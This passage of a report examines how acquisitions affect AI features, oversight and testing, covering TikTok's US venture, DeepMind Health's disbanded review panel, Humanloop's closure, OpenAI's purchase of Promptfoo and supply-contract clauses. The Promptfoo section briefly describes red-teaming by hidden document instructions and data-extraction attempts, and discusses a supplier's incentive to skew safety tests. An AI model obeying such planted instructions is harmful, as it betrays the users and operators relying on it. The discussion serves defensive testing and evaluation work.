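No one appears to have published an audit comparing what similar users saw in their feeds before and after January 22. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a baseline. It reports 323 experiments that used "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users, to record which videos the feed served.

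| Study | Period | What the researchers recorded | Relation to the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues | April 30 to November 2024 | Videos in the feeds of automated accounts | Before only |
| Good Authority | January 1 to 29, 2026 | Posts and views for chosen keywords | Three weeks before and one week after, but no feeds |
| Ibrahim and Girmay | April 3 to 28, 2026 | Public counts for chosen accounts | After only |

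In the 2024 experiments, the feed favoured Republican content. If someone found the same tilt today, it could be older than the stake held by Ellison's company, so the finding alone would not show that he was responsible.

According to an earlier version of the work, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the team had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025. Their data stop on November 11, 2024, more than 14 months before the sale. Repeating the experiments now would help, but any differences between the two sets of feeds could also come from the election result, the new government and a year of new videos.

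A better audit would have started by the autumn of 2025, when the deal was already public, and run the same automated accounts well into 2026. It would also have run matching accounts in another English-speaking country, where ByteDance still controlled the feed. If researchers excluded the days around the outage and still found a change only in the United States, that would suggest the venture caused it. Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, but this one would also have needed to test the phone app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) has since presented a method for doing so.

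Even this design would have lacked the retraining date, which only the venture knows. If the new model went live in June, an audit that ended in April would have measured the old algorithm under new owners. The venture could solve this by publishing the date each retrained model went live.

### A model for disclosure, or a change of hands

Supporters of the deal can argue that it set a higher standard than other technology sales. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) emphasised American majority ownership, a board with security expertise and strict rules for data. TikTok's users learned on the first day who would make moderation decisions, where their data would be and that the algorithm would be retrained. Cursor's customers, by contrast, had to work out what had changed by looking at edits to a web page.

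Critics reply that the deal changed who controls the algorithm without letting anyone else see it. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the Good Authority study, told NPR that researchers have no way to verify what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm. He thought researchers would notice if political videos vanished, but not if the feed shifted slightly.

Both descriptions fit, because the commitments cover the right subjects but give outsiders almost no way to check them. They are more useful for security than for the feed, because an expert can test whether data leaves Oracle's cloud, but a feed "retrained on US user data" could be fairer, more partisan or indistinguishable from the original.

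Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that the venture could show its neutrality by welcoming academic researchers and by hiring respected liberals. Access for researchers would be more convincing than the hires, and X withdrew such access after its own sale. It would also help the venture, because TikTok at present has no good way to disprove accusations of political favours. Guinaudeau and his colleagues warn that a company has less reason to behave well if people will accuse it of such favours regardless.

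## DeepMind Health and Humanloop: oversight and testing that ended after a takeover

Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind invited a panel of outsiders to inspect its work for hospitals and publish its findings. The panel ended when DeepMind handed its hospital app to Google, though the app kept running. In 2025, Humanloop, a platform companies used to test their own AI features, closed when its team joined Anthropic. Its customers kept their AI features but lost the tool they used to test them.

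### A kidney alert without AI

DeepMind's app, Streams, warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage that often causes no early symptoms. The main sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Before Streams, clinicians had to keep checking whether a patient's blood results had arrived among the hundreds that came in each day. The app sent the warning to their phones, along with the patient's other results.

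The warnings in Streams, the app that the hospital trust Royal Free London developed with DeepMind, came from a fixed rule that the National Health Service (NHS) had written. The trust calls the rule "a simple decision tree" in use across the NHS. It put every patient's results through the same steps and did not learn from data, so Streams was not an embedded AI feature.

This makes Streams a clear example of a change in oversight, because the effects can't have come from a new model. DeepMind also hoped to add AI to the app later, so the app's reviewers were in effect preparing to review an AI product.

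Google already owned DeepMind when work on Streams began in 2015. The 2018 move was therefore a reorganisation within one corporate group, so a change-of-control clause would probably not have applied. But the hospitals had contracts with DeepMind, and another Google company had to take these over. This gave the hospitals a say in the transfer, which customers often lack when a buyer acquires a vendor's shares.

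### Promises about patient data

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled in 2017 that the hospital had broken the law by providing records to test the app. One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million. A London court refused to revive his case in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

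DeepMind tried to reassure patients by promising to keep their data away from Google. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said patient data would "at no stage" be linked with Google accounts, products or services, according to IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. A second hospital trust, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, repeated the promise in stronger terms in *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care*, telling patients that nobody could combine the data with Google's services or accounts "under any circumstances".

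DeepMind's website said that patient data would never be "connected" to Google accounts or services, but a DeepMind research project on breast screening was going to use Google's cloud. Storing a scan on Google's computers is different from linking it to the patient's Gmail account, yet a patient could reasonably have taken the promise to rule out both. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) pointed out this ambiguity in its annual report and asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what it meant.

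### What the panel could do

DeepMind Health's oversight panel began with nine members, who did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements. They could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense, and DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year.

They used these powers to commission a security review, which found minor vulnerabilities that DeepMind dealt with. They also asked DeepMind to publish its future hospital contracts, and it posted its contracts with two more trusts on its website. They paid specialists to study how clinicians used the app. The specialists welcomed the removal of a yes-or-no button labelled "will you see this person", because they thought clinicians might misread it.

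The panel depended on DeepMind in other ways. Members were unpaid at first, but in 2018 the panel and DeepMind agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year for each member. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members. Members also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything other than the annual report.

In June 2018 the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to break a promise. It noted that the law would still apply, but that many of DeepMind's commitments went beyond the law. The panel recommended that DeepMind find a way to make those commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

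DeepMind's health lead, Dominic King, replied on June 15 in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He praised the panel's "robust challenges" and promised to keep publishing the contracts and to make their legal terms clearer. His listed next steps did not include a way to bind the owner to promises that went beyond the law.

### The end of the panel

Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that they wanted the app to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". When TechCrunch asked whether the panel would continue, a spokesperson said it had been a structure for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

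The company's reason has some merit, but it supports changing the panel more than ending it. A panel of British public figures might know little about hospitals or privacy law in other countries. But the panel had written that its twelve principles "should apply across the world", and Google could have added foreign members or kept the panel for the British hospitals. The timing was also poor, since outside review would have become more important once the app contained AI.

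Google's next attempt at outside advice on AI was an eight-person ethics council, which it formed in 2019 and cancelled less than two weeks later after anger over some of the appointments, according to Farquhar (2019).

Other forms of oversight remained. The hospitals still controlled the patient data, and Imperial had the right to review the log of who had viewed it. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that the regulator expected the safeguards from its audits to stay in place. In July 2019 the regulator told the Royal Free that it had no outstanding concerns. But hospitals and regulators mostly check whether a company follows the law and its contracts. The panel had also examined prices, the company's business model and the risk that hospitals would become dependent on it, and had published its views.

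The cause is not in doubt here, because the company itself gave the move to Google as the reason the panel would not continue.

### Six hospitals decide

Critics saw the move as a broken promise. The legal scholar Julia Powles called it "trust demolition". King replied that the data belonged to the hospitals and that "at this stage" no contracts had moved, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*. He added that none would move without the hospital's consent.

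The transfers took until September 2019, partly because the contracts had to be renegotiated (Fierce Biotech, *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google*). Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported what each trust decided.

| Hospital trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Transferred |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Transferred |
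| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, dropped after a 2018 pilot | Transferred, with two years left on the contract |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under assessment | Declined |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | AI research on eye scans | Transferred |
| University College London Hospitals | AI research on planning radiotherapy | Transferred |

Yeovil's stated reason for refusing was that it did not need Streams, rather than an objection to Google, and it planned to keep talking to Google Health about future technology. The panel had reported a year earlier that Yeovil did not use the alerts that were the app's main purpose at the Royal Free.

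King kept his word about consent, and the hospitals had ten months to ask questions. But their choice was limited, because the team that ran Streams was leaving DeepMind and a hospital could not keep the app and stay with DeepMind.

The Royal Free also agreed to move Streams to Google's cloud. It said it would remain in control of the data and the move would let it offer the app at its Barnet hospital too. There is no sign that Google linked patients' records to their Google accounts or used the records for advertising. But the move broke Suleyman's promise, read literally, to keep the data apart from Google's "products or services", because Streams was now a Google product running on a Google service.

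DeepMind's openness about contracts also declined. Farquhar, citing New Scientist, wrote in October 2019 that the new agreements between Google Health and the hospitals had not been published, although King had promised the year before to keep publishing them. David Maguire of the King's Fund, a health think tank, said this created "an unnecessary uncertainty". Because the new contracts were unpublished, patients could not compare them with the old ones.

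### Streams closes

Streams seems to have worked well at the Royal Free. An evaluation found that staff missed about 12% of kidney injury cases before the hospital introduced the app and 3% afterwards, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds*. In January 2020 the Royal Free was preparing to give the app to up to 60 doctors and nurses at Barnet Hospital, according to Digital Health's *Google Health’s Streams app to go live at Barnet Hospital* (2020).

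In August 2021 Google confirmed that it would shut down Streams. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) linked the closure to the break-up of Google's health division, which had become public the week before. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, Google said it had made the decision before that reorganisation. Google wanted to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records that it was testing in American hospitals.

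The move to Google may have contributed to the closure of Streams, because the app then had to compete with Google's other health projects for staff and money. But nearly all the NHS trusts had already stopped using it, and the Royal Free's original five-year partnership was about to run out, so DeepMind might also have closed the app if it had kept it.

The Royal Free was still using Streams when the news came. If the panel had still existed, it could have used its next report to examine what the hospital would use instead and whether patients would be at risk during the change.

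### Humanloop's notice to customers

Companies that built AI features used Humanloop's platform to manage their prompts, test the answers and log what the features did in use. A software vendor might rely on the platform to catch a bad change before its own customers did, and those customers might never have heard of Humanloop.

In July 2025 Humanloop emailed its customers that it was being acquired and would close the platform on September 8. *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, reproduces the email. Agenta, a competitor, had written about the closure by July 22, so customers had at least 48 days' notice. That was much more than Anthropic gave Windsurf, but less than OpenAI gave Cursor.

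Humanloop stopped charging customers on July 30 and offered partial refunds on annual subscriptions. On August 13, Humanloop (2025) publicly announced that it was joining Anthropic and repeated the closing date. It warned that all data would be "permanently inaccessible" after that date.

Anthropic appears to have hired Humanloop's people without buying the business, although Humanloop called the deal an acquisition. Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, reports that the three founders and several engineers and researchers moved, while Humanloop's assets and intellectual property did not. Customers would have had little use for a right to end their contracts when Humanloop got a new owner, and would instead have wanted a right to keep the service running long enough to replace it.

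### What an export can save

Humanloop gave customers a migration guide and software for downloading their data through its existing API. It offered tailored help to those with very large logs, and said it would delete customers' data from its servers and backups soon after the closure.

The deletion had a benefit, because logs of an AI feature can contain confidential questions and answers. Customers who used models from Anthropic's competitors also might not have wanted Anthropic to see how those models performed. But customers who missed the deadline lost their records permanently.

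Agenta's *Humanloop Sunsetting* (2025) listed prompts, test data and logs among the things at risk. LangWatch, another competitor, offered in *Humanloop Is sunsetting* (2025) to move customers in less than a day. It promised to import their data but said their evaluations would be "rebuilt and validated". Both companies were advertising, so they had reason to make the danger sound serious and the move sound easy. LangWatch's distinction is still useful, because customers can't run a test from a downloaded record alone.

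Suppose an insurer used Humanloop to check a feature that summarises claims. In June the feature scored 92 out of 100 on a fixed set of claims. In October it scored 85 on the same claims in a new testing tool. The summaries may have got worse, or the new tool may mark them more strictly.

If the insurer saved the June summaries, it can score them with the new tool. A score of 85 for the old summaries would mean that the marking had changed, and a score of 92 would suggest that the feature had changed. If the insurer saved only the June scores, it cannot tell from those which one changed. It could try to regenerate the summaries only if it had kept the old prompt and the supplier still offered the same version of the model.

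A customer moving from Humanloop therefore needed to save the test questions, the answers, the prompt and model version behind each answer, the marking rules and the dates. Ideally, it would also have run the old and new tools side by side before September 8. Customers had about seven weeks to choose a new tool, set it up and finish this work. That was probably enough for a small team with a few tests, but tight for a large company that had to approve a new supplier first.

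### Promptfoo and OpenAI

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, another maker of testing tools, for an undisclosed price. Unlike Humanloop's platform, Promptfoo was to continue, and its founders promised that it would stay open source and keep serving its customers (Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*). They said that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 used it each month.

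Promptfoo began in 2024 as free software for testing prompts and later added a paid platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). The software attacks an AI application to find its weaknesses, for example by hiding an instruction in a document to see whether the application obeys it, or by trying to make it reveal private data. Sacra adds that the platform can turn these weaknesses into rules that block similar inputs and outputs when the application is in use. For customers who use these rules, Promptfoo is part of the safety configuration as well as a way to monitor it.

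OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, once the purchase was final (OpenAI, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, the additions would include automated attacks and reports that companies can use as evidence of oversight. A Frontier customer could then get the model, the platform and the safety tests from the same company.

### What open-source code protects

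An open-source licence generally lets users keep, run and change the version they already have, even if a new owner stops supporting it. If Humanloop's platform had been open source, a customer with enough engineers could have run its own copy after September 8. Users can also read the code to see which tests it contains. If OpenAI removed a test that its own models often failed, someone comparing two versions would probably notice.

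The licence does not oblige anyone to keep improving the software. Attacks on AI models change quickly, and a copy from March 2026 would gradually miss more of them. Volunteers could develop their own version, but the people who know the code best would be working for OpenAI. The licence covers the free software and does not guarantee the paid platform, its support staff or the results customers store there.

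OpenAI has said it will continue to develop the open-source project, which is more than the licence requires. But TechInformed describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited. A project can also remain open while most new work goes into the paid product.

### Can a supplier own the tester?

Promptfoo tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, so OpenAI, as its new owner, would have an interest in the results. OpenAI could in principle make the tests easier for its own models, but such a crude bias would be easy to spot in public code and would damage a product it wants to sell to security teams.

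Smaller choices are harder for outsiders to judge, such as which attacks Promptfoo's engineers write tests for first and how soon they support a competitor's new model. If they discovered an attack that worked especially well on OpenAI's models, they might wait to release the test until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Security researchers often delay publication for this reason, and it protects users. It is unclear whether Promptfoo's engineers would give Anthropic or Google the same time.

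The paid platform's records show where customers' applications are weak, including applications that run on competitors' models. Customers would also need to know whether OpenAI's model developers can see these records.

The companies' main answer is that the tool will stay open and available to its existing users. Ownership by OpenAI could also improve the tests, because OpenAI has more money than a startup and knows more about how its models fail. Promptfoo's users run the tests on their own applications, so they can read the attacks and the responses and judge for themselves, whereas TikTok's users cannot repeat Oracle's code reviews.

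These answers are fairly convincing for an engineer who uses Promptfoo to find and fix bugs. They are less convincing when a company uses a Promptfoo report to persuade a customer or an auditor that an application built on OpenAI's models is safe, because the customer or auditor sees a summary and has not run the tests. In that case, it would be sensible to repeat some of the tests with a tool that no model supplier owns.

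DeepMind's panel shows that a tester can be useful even when it is funded by the company it inspects. Its members chose their own experts and could publish criticism without permission. Promptfoo's staff would be OpenAI employees, and an open-source licence does not give them the same freedom. OpenAI could come closer to the panel's independence by letting an outside group choose the tests for its models and publish the results, including failures.

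## What supply and customer contracts say about a new owner

An embedded AI feature usually depends on a supply contract between the model supplier and the vendor, and a customer contract between the vendor and its customer. A sale of the vendor can disrupt either contract, but the customer can normally enforce only the customer contract. Google (2025) gives third parties no benefits under its cloud terms unless the agreement expressly grants them, and OpenAI did the same in its services agreement of May 2025. So if a supplier drops a vendor, the vendor's customers have to take their complaint to the vendor.

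### What suppliers reserve for themselves

The table compares the standard terms of three suppliers, including Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The "customer" in these terms is the company that accepts them, which for an embedded AI feature is the vendor.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor transfers its contract | Allowed to a successor to "substantially all" of its assets or business, with 30 days' notice | Needs Anthropic's written consent | Needs Google's written consent, except within the vendor's corporate group |
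| The supplier transfers the contract | Same rule, and freely within its group | Allowed within its group or in a sale of "substantially all its business" | Needs the vendor's written consent, except within Google's group |
| The vendor gets a new owner but keeps its contract | No specific rule | No specific rule | Written notice within 30 days *after* the change |
| The supplier ends the contract without a breach | No general right during the term | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
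| The supplier trains on the vendor's data | Only if the vendor explicitly agrees | Not allowed | Only if its data processing addendum allows it |

OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement with a version dated January 1, 2026. The rule on transfers may have changed, although OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still refer to "a permitted assignment".

A vendor that is about to be sold should look first at the supplier's right to end the contract. Anthropic and Google can each do so on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so neither needs a change-of-control clause to drop a vendor whose new owner it dislikes. By contrast, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI had only "a limited time window" to cancel its custom contract with Cursor. That limit would have been pointless if OpenAI could have cancelled at any time, so before the sale Cursor probably had more security than a vendor on standard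 terms.

Anthropic can suspend a vendor in less than 30 days if it reasonably believes the vendor has broken its policies, or if serving the vendor would become illegal or materially more expensive. It promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension. In 2025 Windsurf had less than five days' warning before it lost most of its Claude capacity. Windsurf's contract is not public, so it is unclear which term, if any, Anthropic relied on.

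OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave vendors more stability but created a different risk for OpenAI, because it let a vendor's affiliates, including a parent company, use the service through the vendor's account. A company that bought the vendor's shares would become an affiliate on closing day and could start using it without signing anything. The vendor would be liable for its new owner's actions, but a supplier worried about a particular buyer would still want the right to cancel.

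Suppliers also restrict what vendors do with the models' answers. OpenAI barred vendors from using those answers to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic bars vendors from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and from supporting "any third party's attempt" to do so. If a model developer bought a vendor and the vendor gave it Claude's answers to train a competing model, the vendor would break the contract even though its new parent did the training.

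### How the form of the sale changes the result

Suppose a small company makes a meeting-notes tool that runs on Claude under Anthropic's standard terms. If a buyer purchases all the company's shares, the company keeps its contract rather than assigning it, so it would not normally need Anthropic's consent. If the buyer takes only the tool and its contracts, the supply contract has to be assigned to another company, and that assignment is void without Anthropic's written consent.

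Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) describes the clauses that change this result. It covers contracts for computing power, but supply contracts for models can contain the same types of clause.

| Clause in the supply contract | Share purchase | Reverse triangular merger | Asset purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on assignment without consent | Usually no effect | Usually no effect, but courts disagree | Consent needed |
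| Change of control counts as an assignment | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Right to terminate after a change of control | Supplier may leave | Supplier may leave | Depends on whether the definition includes asset sales |

A drafter might add one sentence to an ordinary ban on assignment: "A change of control of the vendor is an assignment." A purchase of the notes company's shares would then need the supplier's consent.

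Courts disagree about whether a reverse triangular merger requires consent. The Delaware ruling in the Roche case favours buyers who use one, but a federal court in California has decided the question the other way. The California ruling matters here because the standard terms of Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI's 2025 agreement, apply California law to most private American companies. Mayer Brown says the answer may also depend on whether the contract includes a licence to the supplier's intellectual property, and advises buyers not to assume that a share purchase or a reverse triangular merger avoids the need for consent.

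Redress Compliance's *Google's default Section 14.3 pre-authorizes assignment only to an Affiliate* (2026) warns Google's customers that selling their company's shares requires Google's consent, but the wording of Google's terms suggests that it doesn't. A separate clause covers changes of control, including share purchases, and requires only written notice within 30 days afterwards. That notice would have little purpose if every share sale already needed consent in advance. Redress Compliance sells help with negotiating against Google, so it has a reason to stress the danger of the default terms.

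If a vendor needs a supplier's consent, the supplier may be able to charge for it. A supplier with "sole discretion" can ask for concessions. If the supplier has promised not to withhold consent unreasonably, the vendor has grounds to challenge a refusal. Redress Compliance recommends that the supplier also promise that consent will not be unreasonably "conditioned", because it could otherwise agree to the transfer and raise the price.

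A contract can also survive a sale but with worse terms. Mayer Brown warns that a vendor may lose its discount or reserved capacity, or may have to pay the rest of a multi-year spending commitment at once. Customers would not see these costs, but the vendor would have a reason to route their requests to a cheaper model.

Buyers can protect themselves by making the supplier's consent a condition of closing. Mayer Brown calls this aggressive, because it lets an outside company hold up the sale, but thinks it may be right when the contract is essential to the business. Customers would benefit too, since they would know before the new owner took over whether the supplier was staying.

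### Anthropic's rule on owners from unsupported countries

Anthropic also restricts who may own a vendor, whatever form the sale takes. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that firms from places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, had kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic was concerned that the law in those places could force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the company operated abroad. The rule it announced on September 4, 2025 therefore depends on who owns the vendor, not just where the vendor is located.

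The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes the threshold as more than 50% ownership by "firms", in the plural, so two Chinese investors with 30% and 25% would probably count together. A company with exactly 50% Chinese ownership would not exceed the threshold. TikTok's American venture would also be under it if only ByteDance's 19.9% stake counted.

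Indirect stakes also count, but they are harder to add up. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a vendor. Multiplying the two gives 36%, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the vendor, so Anthropic could reasonably treat the vendor as majority-owned. A vendor in this position should ask Anthropic before signing the sale, because its access to Claude depends on the answer.

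Anthropic's commercial terms include its policy on supported regions, and Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for breaching it. A vendor that came under Chinese ownership might therefore lose Claude without the 30 days' notice that Anthropic gives when it ends a contract for convenience. The policy also binds the vendor's own customers. If a Chinese group bought one of them, that customer could lose the right to use a Claude feature even if the vendor's owner had not changed.

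Manus, a maker of AI agents, began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and built its agent partly on Claude. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, whether it could keep Claude would depend on which companies held its shares, not on its founders' nationality or its Singapore address. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 and said that no Chinese ownership would remain, which would have satisfied the rule. Anthropic might still have objected to Meta as a owner because Meta also develops models, and Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf once it expected OpenAI to own it.

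In April 2026, China's government ordered the companies to undo the sale. Reversing a purchase can reopen the question of access, because the vendor may return to its earlier shareholders or go to new ones. A customer that had relied on Meta's ownership would need to find out who owned Manus afterwards.

### What vendors promise their customers

Vendors' standard terms often let the vendor, but not the customer, transfer the contract. Pinterest may assign its terms "without restriction", but its users may not transfer them (ConductAtlas, *Provision record*). Google's agreement, which covers both its cloud services and its office software with AI features, is more even-handed. Google needs the customer's consent to transfer the contract outside its group. It must also report a change of control within 30 days after it happens, but the notice does not give the customer a right to cancel.

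Some vendors also pass their supplier's terms on to the customer. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds customers to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Changes to those terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them, or immediately if a change in the law requires it. These customers have agreed in advance to changes by a company they may never have dealt with. Under the clause they owe duties to Anthropic but have no obvious right to keep receiving Claude through their vendor.

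**Subprocessors.** A customer is most likely to receive formal notice when another company, called a subprocessor, starts to handle its personal data. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) sets out a typical procedure. OpenAI announces changes to its list of subprocessors, and a customer then has 30 days to object. If OpenAI has no workable alternative, or the two sides cannot settle the objection within another 30 days, either side may end the affected services, and the customer gets back any fees prepaid for the period after that.

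The refund makes this one of the more useful ways to leave a standard contract, and a similar clause is worth looking for in other vendors' terms. But OpenAI may announce the change in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have signed up. The procedure also does not apply when work moves between companies already on the list. xAI was among Cursor's listed model suppliers in February 2026, so a similar clause in Cursor's contracts would not have required notice if SpaceX had later sent more requests to Grok.

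Customers have weaker protection when the model itself changes. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice. The current version keeps the five-day limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Five business days is very little time to test a feature properly, and a new model that gave different answers without losing any functions might not count as a material reduction.

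Google promises much longer notice, at least 12 months, before it discontinues a service or an important function. But it owes no notice if it provides a "materially similar" replacement, and it makes exceptions for legal duties, security risks and substantial economic or technical burdens. Zoom, by contrast, can change its mix of models "at any time". A customer who cares about the model would do better with a clause that names the events requiring notice, such as replacing the default model, changing the routing rules or removing a filter.

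A promise not to train on customers' data should survive a sale, but its wording may not cover the new owner. Anthropic's terms bind "permitted successors and assigns", so a company that took over the contract would also take over the ban on training. In a share purchase, the original company still holds the contract, so there is no successor and the new parent is not a party to the contract. For example, Cursor's promise about its own training may not bind SpaceX.

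Confidentiality clauses can fill part of this gap. Anthropic may share a vendor's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it for the contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also allowed sharing with affiliates, which would include a new parent, but only to carry out the agreement. A customer can avoid relying on these clauses by asking for a direct promise: "Neither the vendor nor any present or future affiliate or successor will train models on customer data." The vendor should also agree to make its new parent sign it.

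The promise should continue after the contract ends. Google's list of surviving terms includes its protection of customer data and its duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's 2025 list included neither the ban on training nor the confidentiality section. However, OpenAI had to delete customers' content within 30 days, and its limited rights in that content survived. The law also restricts some attempts to change data promises retroactively.

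Standard audit rights can help a customer check where personal data goes, but they are poorly suited to checking an AI feature. OpenAI allows an audit no more than once a year, at the customer's expense and only as far as data protection law requires. Where the law permits, it can provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. A customer that had used its yearly audit in May could not demand another after a sale in August. A contract could solve that problem by allowing an extra audit within, say, 60 days of any change of control, ideally one that also covers routing records, system prompts and filter settings.

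A customer should export its data before requesting deletion or letting the contract end. Google's terms generally end a customer's access to its data when the contract ends. OpenAI's addendum lets the customer choose whether personal data is returned or deleted at that point. Anthropic destroys confidential information on request, except for backup copies and anything the law requires it to keep.

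A customer also has to ask the vendor and the supplier separately to delete its data. If the supplier deletes its copy of a prompt, the vendor may still have one, and in a share purchase that copy stays with the vendor under its new owner. A customer who does not want the buyer to have its old data should ask for deletion before the sale closes.

### Ninety days' notice from a supplier that gives 76

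A supply contract and a customer contract can each look reasonable and still be incompatible. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on August 14, 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice and proposed to end access on November 12, which was 76 days after the notice and 90 days after the closing.

OpenAI said 76 days was the longest notice the contract allowed. If that is true, the end of the notice period, 90 days after the change of control, suggests that the contract set a 90-day limit. If so, each day OpenAI spent deciding gave everyone else one day less of warning. The contract is not public, so the round number could also be a coincidence.

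Suppose a vendor in Cursor's position had promised a bank 90 days' notice before removing a model. Even if it wrote to the bank within minutes of hearing from OpenAI, the 90 days would end on November 26, two weeks after the model was due to disappear, so the vendor could not keep its promise. The gap would be wider under other suppliers' terms.

| Supplier's notice to the vendor | Days | Shortfall if the vendor owes customers 90 days |
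|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Cursor, 2026 | 76 | 14 |
| Anthropic's standard terms, termination without a breach | 30 | 60 |
| Google Cloud's standard terms, termination without a breach | 30 | 60 |
| Anthropic to Windsurf, 2025 | Fewer than 5 | More than 85 |

The vendor could have met the deadline only by warning the bank on August 14, before OpenAI had announced a decision. A warning that a supplier might leave may not count as notice under the contract. It can also cause needless work if the supplier stays.

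The remedy belongs in the supply contract. The supplier's notice has to be at least as long as the notice the vendor owes its customers, plus the time the vendor needs to prepare its own. For a vendor that owes 90 days and needs 10 to prepare, the clause could read:

> The supplier may terminate because of a change of control only by written notice. Termination takes effect no sooner than 100 days after the vendor receives the notice. Until then, the supplier will continue to provide the existing models at the existing capacity.

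The clause would also have to override any general right to terminate on 30 days' notice, or the supplier could use that right instead. The promise about capacity matters because Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude through a cut in capacity. With such a clause, notice on August 28 could not have ended Cursor's access before December 6.

A supplier could reasonably object to spending more than three months serving a company it distrusts. It could limit its risk by withholding new models during that time, as OpenAI did with Cursor, and by keeping the right to suspend access for actual misuse. Few small vendors could persuade a large supplier to accept the clause.

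A vendor whose supplier will not guarantee 90 days' notice of changes cannot keep a flat promise of 90 days to its own customers, so it should promise them less. It could give 90 days' notice of changes it chooses itself, and pass on notice of changes the supplier imposes within two working days of receiving it. If the supplier forces a change of model and the replacement does not suit a customer, that customer should be able to leave with a refund.

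A vendor that had to compensate its customers for a missing model would probably have to pay most of the compensation itself. Anthropic does not cover the cost of buying a substitute service, and it caps most claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. It also accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension under its terms.

### What small customers can get

Large customers can negotiate, and they have the most influence before they sign. Redress Compliance points out that a clause is much easier to change while the seller is trying to close a deal than after a corporate sale is public. A signed order can also protect a customer from later changes to the terms. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, most changes did not apply to orders both sides had already signed, but this protection did not cover purchases made through an automated web page.

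Customers who buy through a web page usually have to accept the terms as they are. Their main protection is the ability to leave, which is easier with a short subscription, though that can cost more. According to Redress Compliance, the Business Standard plan for Google's office software costs $14 per user per month with an annual commitment and $16.80 without one. A company with 40 employees would pay $1,344 more a year to be able to leave at the end of any month.

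Google applies material changes to its office software agreement only when a customer's subscription renews, so an annual subscriber can keep the old terms for up to a year, while a monthly subscriber may get the new ones within weeks. The better plan depends on whether the customer worries more about being unable to leave or about the terms changing.

Small customers can also sign up for subprocessor notices, save dated copies of the terms and export their data regularly, none of which needs the vendor's agreement. Before buying, they can ask how much notice the vendor's main supplier must give after a change of control. A vendor that refuses to share its supply contract can still state the number of days, which lets a customer judge whether the vendor's own promise of notice is realistic.

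## How to measure whether a feature changed after a sale

A customer who wants to leave a contract because an AI feature got worse must first show that the feature changed. The vendor holds the best evidence, such as its routing records and old system prompts, and may not share it. But the customer can send the feature the same questions before and after the sale and compare the answers. The customer can also record some of the data that leaves its own devices.

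### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test that allows for this and needs only the text of the answers. The test compares several answers to each prompt from the service with several from a reference. The reference can be a model's published weights or the same service at an earlier date, which is the useful choice after a sale.

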